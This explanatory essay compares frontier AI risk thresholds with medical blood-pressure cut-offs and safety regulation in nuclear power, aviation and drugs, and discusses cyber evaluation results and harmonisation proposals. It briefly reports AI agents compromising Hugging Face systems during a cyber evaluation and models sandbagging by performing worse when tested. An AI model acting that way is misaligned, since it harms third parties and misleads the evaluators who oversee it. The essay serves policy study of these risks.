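OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it improved protections against misuse, and it limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

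OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, but this followed a security incident that did not involve Astra. During a cyber evaluation, AI agents had compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause is therefore not a simple example of what a Critical rating requires.

In September, OpenAI released a model with its most serious cyber rating, five months after Anthropic had withheld a model with no cyber rating. Neither decision was necessarily wrong, because OpenAI had stronger safeguards in September than in April. But someone who knew only the two labels would probably have guessed that OpenAI's model was the one withheld.

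### What outside tests of Astra found

Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra was clearly stronger than its predecessor, but it solved none of the hardest challenges. This does not contradict OpenAI's rating, because OpenAI's definition of Critical does not refer to Irregular's levels. But if a regulator had set its threshold at Irregular's Elite level, Astra would have been below it.

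AISI's hardest test gave a much more alarming result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network with the security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

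| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Chance matters much less here than it did in April. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least 74% under the same conditions, by the same method that gives a range of 3% to 56% for 2 successes in 10. The success rates no longer distinguish the two Astra models, but the newer one took little more than a third of the time and cost less than half as much.

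More runs would not correct a problem with the test itself. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. Repeating such a test would make the average result steadier, but it may still be wrong, as with repeated blood pressure readings from a cuff that doesn't fit.

AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its result is evidence of what the models can do rather than what an ordinary user could get them to do. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns ability, so testing without safeguards was the right way to check the rating. Constantin reports that AISI considers the results consistent with a Critical rating for both models.

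The head start makes the perfect scores weaker evidence than they appear, but the evidence is still considerable because GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and both newer models succeeded every time. OpenAI's own tests on well-protected software also support the rating.

AISI published results from the December test only for OpenAI's models, so they can't be used to repeat the April comparison between companies. AISI said it expected to test other developers' models in future. Until it does, nobody can say whether Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's best models would do as well on the same network, or how those companies would classify that ability.

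### A threshold met on a forecast

When Anthropic declared on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for faster AI research, it relied on a forecast rather than observations of its current models. OpenAI's Critical rating, by contrast, described a model the company had already tested.

METR had published an independent assessment five days earlier, after studying Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because the public version leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up their work.

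METR's estimate and Anthropic's statement are compatible. METR measured improvement on tasks with clear instructions and success criteria. Models may improve more slowly at vaguer work, such as deciding which research problem to pursue. Anthropic's threshold covers AI progress as a whole, so the company could accept that one kind of ability was improving twice as fast and still decline to say it had seen the overall pace of progress double.

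OpenAI assesses the same danger by testing whether a model can do the work of a good mid-career research engineer. In one test, it gave GPT-5.5 a set of 41 real faults from its research experiments, which had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. The model's median score was 50.5%. Another test used 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. The best of the three models tested, the older GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 5.8%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 was below High, and in July it concluded the same about GPT-5.6.

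The two companies could disagree about the same model. If it made many small research tasks much faster but could not do an engineer's whole job, Anthropic might find that progress had doubled, while OpenAI might find that the model was still below High. Both could be correct because they would have measured different things.

AISI could check OpenAI's Critical rating by giving the models a new network to attack, but outsiders can check Anthropic's forecast only by waiting to see how fast its models improve. A slower pace would not prove that Anthropic was wrong to take precautions, because it had to decide before it knew the outcome.

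## Where does the medical comparison hold, and where does it fail?

In February 2025, nuclear and aviation specialists joined AI developers, officials and researchers at a summit in Paris to discuss thresholds for frontier AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published an account of the discussion, *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (the Centre for the Governance of AI has a paper with the same title). One heading in the OECD account is "Beware the analogy". Aviation regulators can require that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Participants thought a similar limit would be hard to set for AI because the models are new, keep changing and have many uses, and there is little data on past incidents. Others pointed out that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

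A comparison can be useful even when two fields differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and power. Many used the comparison to find concepts or to work out what would fail, and neither use requires the fields to be closely alike. Several, for example, considered an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and warned that software would be much harder to monitor than nuclear material. The blood pressure case can help in the same way, as long as its lessons don't depend on a similarity that the two fields lack.

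### Where the comparison holds

Blood pressure and AI ability both vary by degree, and thresholds divide each into categories. One measure of AI ability is how often a model completes a simulated attack. But the danger from AI may rise less smoothly than the danger from blood pressure. A plan for a weapon is useless if one essential step fails, so a small improvement in a model could make a large difference. An AI threshold might therefore mark a real change in danger, as the HbA1c cut-off for diabetes roughly marks a change in the risk of eye damage. So far, though, developers have set their thresholds mainly by judgement.

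Values affect the choice of cut-off in both fields. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* describes three decisions behind any limit on risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to deal with uncertainty about both. The blood pressure panels faced the same decisions when considering whether low-risk people should take pills for years. The OECD's account adds that expressing a limit as a precise probability can hide the judgement behind it.

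Drug regulators also differ in how much uncertainty they accept. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration is more willing than the European Medicines Agency to accept trials that have no comparison group. It describes this as a difference in preference, which science cannot settle. An AI company makes a similar choice when its tests neither confirm nor rule out a dangerous ability.

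Measurement rules can change the label in both fields, but they probably matter more in AI. In medicine, the choice of averaging rule mostly affects patients within a few mmHg of a cut-off. In AI, simply allowing more attempts can make a model that usually fails almost certain to pass.

Labels can also differ more than actions do. All four medical bodies would prescribe drugs at 145/92, although their labels for that reading differ in how serious they sound. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted a model with no cyber rating more tightly than OpenAI restricted one it had rated High. *FDA first to global follow-on* reports a similar pattern among fast-tracked cancer drugs. In 19 of 28 European approvals, the regulator used the same main trials as the FDA but differed on at least one part of the analysis, and both regulators still approved the drugs. The comparison covers only drugs that Europe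 later approved, so it cannot show how often the two reach opposite decisions.

### AI has no equivalent of mmHg

A blood pressure of 145 refers to the same physical quantity in Boston and Berlin, but AI evaluators have no such shared quantity for dangerous abilities. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate these abilities, describes existing results as specific to one company, limited to one ability, or impossible to combine into a single profile. It notes that many AI governance proposals nevertheless assume that comparable measurements from outsiders exist.

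A more basic problem, identified in *Position* (2025), is that evaluators often treat a test score as a measurement of capability without defining "capability" for that test. One company could say that a model can break into a network because it usually succeeds, while another could say so because it succeeded once.

People can create units where none exist, though. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that people agreed on the metre, first defined as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and that scientists had to construct a scale for temperature. Laboratories had to make their HbA1c results comparable before doctors could use the same cut-off for diabetes.

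Researchers have begun similar work on AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines results from many tests into one scale of general capability. If models A and B took one test and models B and C took another, B's results link the two tests, so researchers can compare A with C. The method estimates how hard each test is and how capable each model is.

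A scale of general capability does not measure danger. Bengio and colleagues report that developers can keep a model from learning about biological threats by filtering its training data. Two models with the same overall score could therefore differ greatly in how much they would help someone make a biological weapon. A scale for that danger would probably have to measure biological ability separately. It would also have to compare the model's performance with people's, since companies define their thresholds by comparison with novices and experts. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* acknowledges the objection that comparing AI with people in this way may be wishful thinking, because tasks that are hard for people may be easy for AI and vice versa.

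AI developers can't state their thresholds the way medical societies state blood pressure cut-offs, because they have no shared unit of measurement. But a shared unit wouldn't end the disagreement, since medical societies have disagreed about cut-offs while using the same one.

### Catastrophes leave too few cases to count

The researchers who linked blood pressure to risk in 2002 had about 56,000 deaths to study. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of models with freely downloadable weights, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety.

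Ten years without a catastrophe would be too short a record to rule out a very dangerous technology. If the chance of a catastrophe were 26% every year, there would be about a 5% chance of getting through ten years without one (0.74¹⁰). The record would also mostly describe older models, which may be much less capable than the next one.

Regulators in other fields have set limits without waiting for many disasters. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) says that experts agreed on aviation's one-in-a-billion standard. Engineers can calculate from part failures, which are common enough to count, whether an aircraft meets it. If an aircraft can keep flying unless three independent systems all fail in the same hour, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in that hour, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion.

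This calculation is harder to apply to AI than the idea of setting a limit. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust numerical assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Several filters on a model may also share a weakness, which an attacker will look for. Multiplying their failure rates as if the filters failed independently would then make the model seem much safer than it is.

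*Bounding the Black Box* discusses AI in settings such as emergency response and hospital triage, where people have no agreed failure rate and no accident record from which to derive one. It argues that regulators would have to help the public agree on one, because no norm exists to write down. Their help seems even more necessary for catastrophic risks.

### Developers set thresholds for their own products

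Medical societies do not sell blood pressure drugs. Their panel members may have ties to industry or be attached to their own research, but the societies have no product launch to lose if they choose a low cut-off. AI developers, by contrast, write the thresholds, run many of the tests and decide what the results mean, and a strict decision may delay their own product.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024 and found wide concern about this (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). They converted the answers to a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

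| Statement | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts therefore opposed leaving thresholds entirely to companies, but on average they didn't want governments to set them alone either. Private-sector experts gave an average score of 0.5 to the idea that companies should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 for everyone else. Most of the people invited belonged to the OECD's own network of AI experts, so the results may not represent the whole field.

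One defence of the current arrangement is that developers know their models best, and a threshold they publish in advance can restrain them. The Centre for the Governance of AI's paper argues that setting a limit on risk makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It also warns that a limit gives the company a reason to produce low estimates of risk. A company can also rewrite its threshold, as Anthropic did several times in 2026.

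Companies also don't always explain how they chose a limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework at 0% both for consulting the public or regulators about how much risk to accept and for justifying any departure from the risk norms of other industries. Medical guidelines usually cite the evidence for each recommendation and grade its quality. AI developers could do the same, but their conflict of interest is greater, so outside checks are more important than they are in medicine.

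### The harm from AI falls largely on outsiders

A patient can refuse blood pressure drugs, and one who takes them gets both the dizziness and the lower risk of stroke. But the people who would die in an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, because the company does not bear all the harm its product causes.

This affects where a self-interested company would put its threshold. If a company should add safeguards at a 5% chance of danger but counts only a tenth of their benefit, the formula for treatment thresholds implies that it would wait until the chance reached about 34%, even if its test results were perfect.

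A lax AI developer can also undo other developers' precautions. Patients in Germany are no worse off if an American doctor ignores the guideline, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one capable model with weak safeguards. Competition can make this worse. One study in Hatz's review found that safety investments can increase overall risk if they encourage companies to release immature systems sooner.

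Some medical treatments affect people other than the patient. Unnecessary antibiotics, for example, encourage resistant bacteria, which can spread to people who never took the drugs. Blood pressure is a poor guide to shared risks like this, and infectious disease would be a better one. A careful developer's precautions still have some value. If its model is well ahead of the others, safeguards can keep dangerous abilities away from attackers until rivals catch up.

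### Released weights cannot be recalled

A doctor who mistakenly labels a patient hypertensive can usually correct the record and stop the drugs, but a company can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that the resulting risks spread across borders and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. It calls for developers to test for the worst misuse before release, including what happens if someone retrains the model to cause harm.

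The difference is smaller for models that stay on the company's own servers, because the company can add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model, as long as nobody has stolen the weights. It still can't undo harm that people have already done with the model. Open weights also have benefits, including for safety, because they let more researchers study how capable models behave.

Whether a mistake can be reversed depends on how the model is released as well as on the model itself. A company could reasonably require stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before offering the same model through its own service. Blood pressure guidelines have no close equivalent, since how a patient receives a diagnosis doesn't determine whether the doctor can withdraw it.

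### AI models change quickly and may recognise tests

The medical comparison fails partly because AI changes much faster than the human body. Human arteries work much as they did in 1993, when American and international panels settled on a threshold of 140/90. Bengio and colleagues report that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years. A test that separates safe models from dangerous ones today may be too easy to tell them apart next year.

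Medical societies also revise their cut-offs, so change alone doesn't make thresholds pointless. But AI developers need to be careful about what they compare new models with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers variously use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models or competitors' models. A baseline that moves with each release can hide a gradual rise in danger, and this can happen across the whole industry if companies compare themselves with their rivals. European transport regulators use a related rule that prevents a gradual decline in safety by requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing ones.

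Models may also perform differently because they are being tested. Measurement can affect blood pressure too, as the white-coat effect shows, but patients don't choose their readings, and the effect usually makes them look less healthy than they are. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models performed worse in evaluations than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. This resembles masked hypertension, in which a patient's blood pressure is normal in the clinic but high elsewhere.

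Doctors can look for masked hypertension by having patients measure their blood pressure at home. An AI company can similarly monitor a model in ordinary use, but by then people may already be misusing it. Repeating the test would not help if the model recognised it every time. Testers would need to make the test harder to recognise or find evidence that doesn't depend on the model's performance.

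### What nuclear power, aviation, food and drugs offer

Industries that expose the public to danger provide examples of governments holding companies to safety standards, which blood pressure guidelines can't. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report by Behrens and Özcan for the Centre for Future Generations, compares AI with nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In all four, governments decide what level of safety is acceptable and companies have to show that they meet it. Inspectors return after the first approval, and regulators can often withdraw a licence.

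Behrens and Özcan call AI an "inversion" of this system because developers decide both how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. They based this on company policies as of October 2024. Newer laws in California and the EU require thresholds but let developers choose the level, so much of the criticism still applies.

#### Nuclear power

The nuclear industry has an international agency and shared safety standards, but countries still set different limits. American regulators require a reactor's risk of core damage to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year, while the French limit is 1 in 100,000. A fleet of 100 reactors exactly at the limit would average one such accident a century under the American rule and one every thousand years under the French.

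British regulators rely less on fixed numbers. An operator has to reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. Regulators still treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk between those limits, somewhat like a blood pressure reading in the ESC's "elevated" category, leads to a closer look instead of an automatic decision.

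Choosing a numerical limit still involves value judgments. American nuclear regulators compare the risk to people near a plant with the average risk from other ways of producing energy, while British officials have compared it with everyday dangers such as road accidents. Both comparisons are sensible, but they can lead to different limits.

#### Aviation

Aircraft cross borders, so countries need similar enough rules to accept one another's flights. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets common standards, which national authorities adapt and enforce. AI models cross borders even more easily, so aviation is a better guide than blood pressure to risks that one country can impose on another.

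Aviation also shows how oversight can fail. Two Boeing aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing more than 300 people. Investigators found that Boeing had not shared critical information about the risks. An AI regulator that relied on a developer's private tests could have the same problem, whatever threshold it chose.

#### Food and drugs

Food regulators limit hazards such as pesticide residues, but they also check production. Manufacturers identify the steps where they can prevent a hazard, and inspectors check what they do there. AI developers could treat training data, security and internal use as similar checkpoints, so that safety would not depend entirely on testing the finished model.

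Drug regulation is the closest of the four to blood pressure treatment, because regulators weigh a drug's benefits for patients against its side effects. Unlike a guideline panel, a regulator can keep a product off the market. Companies must also keep collecting reports of harm after approval, and the regulator can change its decision. A similar process would work for AI models that a company can withdraw, but it would come too late for models whose weights have been published.

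These systems often began after a disaster. Thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, led to much stricter drug regulation in the 1960s. The United States passed a dam safety law in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Behrens and Özcan argue that AI regulators should learn from other industries' disasters instead of waiting for their own. Regulators who act early will have less evidence and may choose poor rules, so they would need a way to revise them.

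### Which lessons transfer?

The lessons about labels and measurement transfer best to AI because they don't require it to resemble the human body. Lessons that assume the harm stays with the patient, or that a doctor can correct mistakes, transfer least well.

| Lesson from blood pressure | How well it transfers to AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare what bodies do as well as the labels they use | Strongly | Companies' ratings and restrictions have already differed in this way |
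| Report how each result was obtained | Strongly | Test conditions can change an AI result more than averaging rules change a blood pressure reading |
| Explain the values behind a cut-off | Strongly | Evidence alone does not choose the line in either field |
| Make measurements comparable before sharing a numerical cut-off | Moderately | Researchers can build common scales, but have none yet for most dangerous abilities |
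| Combine the measurement with an estimate of risk | Moderately | The principle is sound, but AI has few outcomes with which to check the estimates |
| Confirm a worrying result before acting | Weakly | Delay may allow harm that nobody can reverse |
| Revise cut-offs as long trials report | Weakly | Models change too fast, and researchers cannot run trials of catastrophes |
| Let each body choose its own cut-off | Very weakly | One developer's lax threshold can endanger people everywhere |

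## Should AI thresholds be harmonised, and which part of them?

A careless AI developer can endanger people who have never used its products, so the case for harmonising thresholds is stronger in AI than in medicine. But developers could share several things without adopting a common threshold, and some of those are much closer to ready than others.

### Four things developers could share

| Option | What developers would share | What each would still decide |
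|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | The meaning of words such as "novice" and "uplift" | Its tests, thresholds and responses |
| Shared measurement | A test with the same tools, computing budget and number of attempts | Its thresholds and responses |
| Common floor | A shared test and a minimum threshold | Whether to be stricter |
| One identical threshold | A shared test and a single threshold for everyone | At most, how to respond |

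Suppose a model completes a simulated cyberattack in 3 of 10 attempts. With a shared vocabulary, two companies would agree on what "completes" means, but one might have given the model ten times the computing budget. With shared measurement, they would get similar results, but one might call 3 in 10 dangerous and the other might not. A common floor of 1 in 10 would require both to add safeguards, and either could still choose to add them at a lower success rate, which an identical threshold would not allow.

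Medicine has tried versions of the middle two. Laboratories made their HbA1c results comparable before diabetes specialists agreed on a cut-off, and the ISH's "essential" tier is a minimum that better-equipped clinics can exceed.

### The industry's shared biological threshold

AI companies have come closest to a shared vocabulary in biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compares the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. All six had a version of the same threshold, which a model crosses if it significantly helps people with limited scientific training obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources they have.

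The agreement is loose. The companies describe the help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge for themselves how much help that means. The companies also used different baselines. OpenAI and Anthropic used fixed years, while Amazon compared its models with other publicly available research and tools.

OpenAI and Microsoft also used different terms for people with similar training. OpenAI used "novice" for someone with a basic technical background. Microsoft called someone with a science or engineering education "medium-skilled" and used "low-skilled" for people with less. Both companies put help for people with some training at their High level. A reader who assumed that "novice" meant "low-skilled" would match OpenAI's High level to Microsoft's Critical level, which is one level too high.

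The companies had also not settled what evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold. The Forum recommends using several kinds of test together, but says it is unclear which combination is enough. Two companies could therefore accept the same threshold, run the same tests and reach different conclusions.

### Turning a capability into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose a way to compare cyber and biological thresholds that companies have written in different words. They estimate how much harm a model at each threshold would cause, so that the thresholds share a unit. For one kind of attack, the harm expected in a year is:

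**number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success**

The harm a model adds is this figure with the model available, minus the figure without it. The researchers add up the results for every kind of attack, then multiply the total by 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's service, by 2 if anyone can download the weights, or by almost 0 if only the company's staff have access.

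Their worked example is a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, and divide this among ten kinds of attack. One is ransomware against large organisations, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment. The researchers assume 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed and cause $4 million of harm each, for a total of $100 billion.

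They then assume that public access to the model would lead to 5,000 more attempts, a 10% increase, and that 60% of these would succeed. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Similar calculations for the other nine kinds of attack bring the total to $67.9 billion.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8 billion |
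| Anyone, through the company's service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through the service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Approved partners only | $0.32 billion |
| The company's staff only | Under $0.01 billion |

To judge which of these is acceptable, the researchers use the $1 billion figure from California's definition of catastrophic risk. That is about 1.5% of $67.9 billion, so the company would have to cut exposure to the model's dangerous abilities to about 1.5% of what public access would allow. It could still admit more than 1.5% of the public if it kept out nearly all the people likely to cause harm.

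### How far can anyone trust the $67.9 billion?

Anterola and colleagues say that the inputs are their own assumptions, chosen to illustrate the method. The $500 billion comes from outside research, but its plausible range runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The added harm scales with it, so the exposure target could be anywhere from about 7% to 0.7%. The researchers chose the numbers for each kind of attack to add up to $500 billion. They also have no measurements to support their figures for who can use the model, including those that make access for approved partners look acceptable.

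The 60% success rate comes from Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 attempts on The Last Ones, a simulated network with no defenders. The researchers also estimated the rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, which gave 8.4%. With that figure, the added harm from ransomware against large organisations would fall from $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. The researchers don't resolve the disagreement between the two estimates.

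Other simplifications make the estimate too high in some ways and too low in others. The calculation leaves out defenders' use of AI to find and fix weaknesses. If defenders cancelled three-quarters of the harm from the most common attacks, such as phishing, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The calculation also counts only extra attempts. If existing criminals used the model too and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, ransomware against large organisations alone would cause another $20 billion of harm.

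The total also depends surprisingly little on the ability that prompted the concern. If the model never completed The Last Ones and the other assumptions stayed the same, the estimate would still be $49.9 billion, because most of the harm comes from simple attacks on huge numbers of people. Taken literally, the $1 billion limit would therefore rule out public access even to models that fail the test completely. The limit and the estimate also measure different things, since California's $1 billion refers to damage from a single incident and the estimate adds up harm over a whole year.

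These figures are too uncertain for a regulator to use as a legal limit, but the method is still useful because it separates assumptions that a company's threshold would otherwise leave unstated. Someone who thinks the estimate is too high has to say whether the problem is the number of attacks, their success rate, the damage or the safeguards, and researchers could study each of these.

### A cyber floor that any single success would trigger

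The cyber floor that Anterola and colleagues propose doesn't depend on the dollar estimate. It has several levels, and the lowest applies when a model's success rate on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero. The model gets 100 million tokens per attempt, and the tester fixes the number of attempts in advance. No model had completed the test before 2026, so the researchers consider the first completions a real change in ability. They also argue that zero is easier to defend than a figure such as 5%, which someone would have to justify.

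To avoid relying on one lucky result, they apply the rule to the lower end of a confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably consistent with the result. A model crosses the floor if the lower end is above zero. This doesn't protect against luck, because a single success rules out a true rate of zero and so puts the lower end above zero. For 1 success in 10 attempts, the lower end is about 0.25%. The rule is therefore the same as "at least one success", and whether a weak model crosses the floor depends heavily on how many attempts it gets.

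The table compares this rule with a stricter one that requires the lower end of a 95% interval to be above 5%. Meeting it would take at least 3 successes in 10 attempts, or 5 in 30.

| Model's true success rate | Crosses proposed floor, 10 attempts | Crosses proposed floor, 30 attempts | Crosses stricter floor, 10 attempts | Crosses stricter floor, 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
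| 5% | 40% | 79% | 1% | 2% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99% | 32% | 74% |

A model that succeeds 5% of the time would cross the proposed floor in 40% of ten-attempt tests and 79% of thirty-attempt tests. Two companies with equally capable models could easily get different results, and a company that wanted to stay below the floor would have a reason to run fewer attempts. Anterola and colleagues require testers to choose the number of attempts beforehand but don't say what it should be, so a shared floor would need to set one number for everyone.

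The stricter rule would rarely flag a model with a 5% success rate, but with ten attempts it would also miss a model with a 20% success rate about two times in three. In the first results from April 2026, GPT-5.5 had 1 or 2 successes in 10, depending on the source, and Mythos Preview had 3. Both would have crossed the proposed floor, but only Mythos Preview would have crossed the stricter one. More attempts would make the stricter rule less likely to miss a dangerous model. There is also a good case for accepting some false alarms, because a missed danger may do far more harm than unnecessary safeguards.

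In the proposed floor, a first success on The Last Ones also quickly stopped separating the leading models from one another, because by December GPT-6 Astra was completing AISI's much harder Zero Energy network in every finished run. It could still catch a less advanced developer with weak safeguards. The floor's higher levels concern models that can find unknown software flaws by themselves and break into well-defended networks.

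### Why there is no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach on biological weapons and decided they could not set a floor. They divide an attack into six stages: planning, getting materials, altering the agent, preparing it for use, releasing it and avoiding detection. An attacker has to get through all of them, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

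This makes the hardest stages very important. In an invented example with only three stages, an attacker has a 50% chance of planning the attack correctly, a 2% chance of getting the materials and a 5% chance of making and releasing the weapon. The overall chance of success is 0.05%. A model that made the planning perfect would double this, but only to 0.1%. Tests that measure planning alone could therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is.

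But the hard stages may be easier than they look. If an attacker has two independent ways to get materials and each has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Automated laboratories could also reduce the need for practical skill.

Researchers have little evidence for estimating these chances. There are thousands of incident reports on cybercrime, but almost none on sophisticated biological attacks, which are very rare. Anterola and colleagues also found no single test that covers a whole attack, leaves models room to improve, and has been checked by people outside the company that made it. The closest are Anthropic's trials, which compare the plans people make with and without a model. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and people using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just short of the 2 that Anthropic had chosen in advance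 as a warning sign. The trials were small and were reported without uncertainty ranges, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little.

The researchers instead describe what a floor could look like once better evidence exists. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would run thousands of simulations using their estimates to reflect the uncertainty. A model might cross the floor if, in at least a tenth of these simulations, it more than doubled an attacker's chance of success, mainly by helping at the hardest stages. Companies already use similar words for this threshold but lack a way to measure it.

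### A floor for faster AI research

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues look for the least demanding threshold that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have in effect already accepted, which they identify as AI progress at five times the usual rate for at least three months. They do not try to estimate harm, because nobody has seen AI research speed itself up in this way before.

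They reconcile this with Anthropic's much lower multiple by counting the extra months of progress. A company that moves at twice the usual rate for a year makes two years' progress, a gain of 12 months. One that moves at five times the usual rate for three months makes 15 months' progress, also a gain of 12 months. The match depends on reading OpenAI's "several months" as three. At six months, OpenAI's threshold would require a gain of 24 months.

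The researchers measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale of general capability. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview, which came out 134 days later, scored 161. That is a rate of about 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, well below five times.

This is the most practical of the three proposals because the data already exist, but it would take effect late. The threshold that Anthropic declared met in November 2026 is only a doubling, and METR's estimate that month was also about double. A floor is supposed to be less strict than the strictest company's threshold, but one this lenient might not apply until after AI had transformed the research.

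The index also can't show why progress sped up, and a company might just have bought more computers. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may call for more safeguards whatever its cause, since it leaves less time to prepare for new dangers.

### Would a limit on risk be easier to share?

A shared limit on risk would define how much harm is too much and leave companies to work out which capabilities would cause it. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* gives several reasons to want one. Cyber, biological and other dangers can all be measured in deaths or dollars, whereas companies that set a separate capability threshold for each danger may unknowingly tolerate far more risk from one than from another. A limit on risk is also less likely to become outdated, because it doesn't prescribe safeguards and a company could switch to a cheaper way of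 meeting it.

But regulators would have to check the risk estimates, and companies would have an incentive to make them low. The paper suggests asking separate assessors to estimate separate steps, such as planning an attack and obtaining the materials, so that no single person controls the final figure. That would make cheating harder, but it would not supply the missing evidence.

In other industries, regulators who measure risk in the same unit don't always set the same limit. Many accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for an individual, possibly because they copied one another. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly chance they accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference. The worst AI risks are more like these large accidents.

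The numbers are also easy to misread unless regulators agree on what they cover. American rocket launches once had three separate limits of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million. The old limits added up to 90 in a million, so the total barely changed, even though the new limit is more than three times as high as each old one. Two AI companies could likewise publish the same limit while one applied it to each danger separately and the other to all dangers combined.

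### What would harmonisation gain?

The clearest benefit is that outsiders could compare companies. At present, a company that releases a model quickly and a rival that delays a similar model for three months to add safeguards can both say they follow a safety framework. Customers and officials can't easily see the difference, so the careful company loses business and gets little credit. Anterola and colleagues argue that this puts pressure on companies to weaken their standards, and that a common minimum standard would reduce that pressure.

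The floor would have had a modest effect in April 2026. It would have required stronger safeguards for both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview anyway, so access to that model might not have changed. But the restriction would have followed from a rule that outsiders could read in advance, and a less cautious company with the same model would also have had to add safeguards.

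A floor relieves the pressure only if the important competitors accept it, because a company that signs up may still lose customers to one that doesn't.

### What could go wrong?

A rule can stay in force after it stops being useful. If a law in April had required only one test, The Last Ones, companies might still have been reporting the result in December, when it was no longer very informative. A floor for AI therefore needs a review deadline, and probably a test that officials can replace without a new law.

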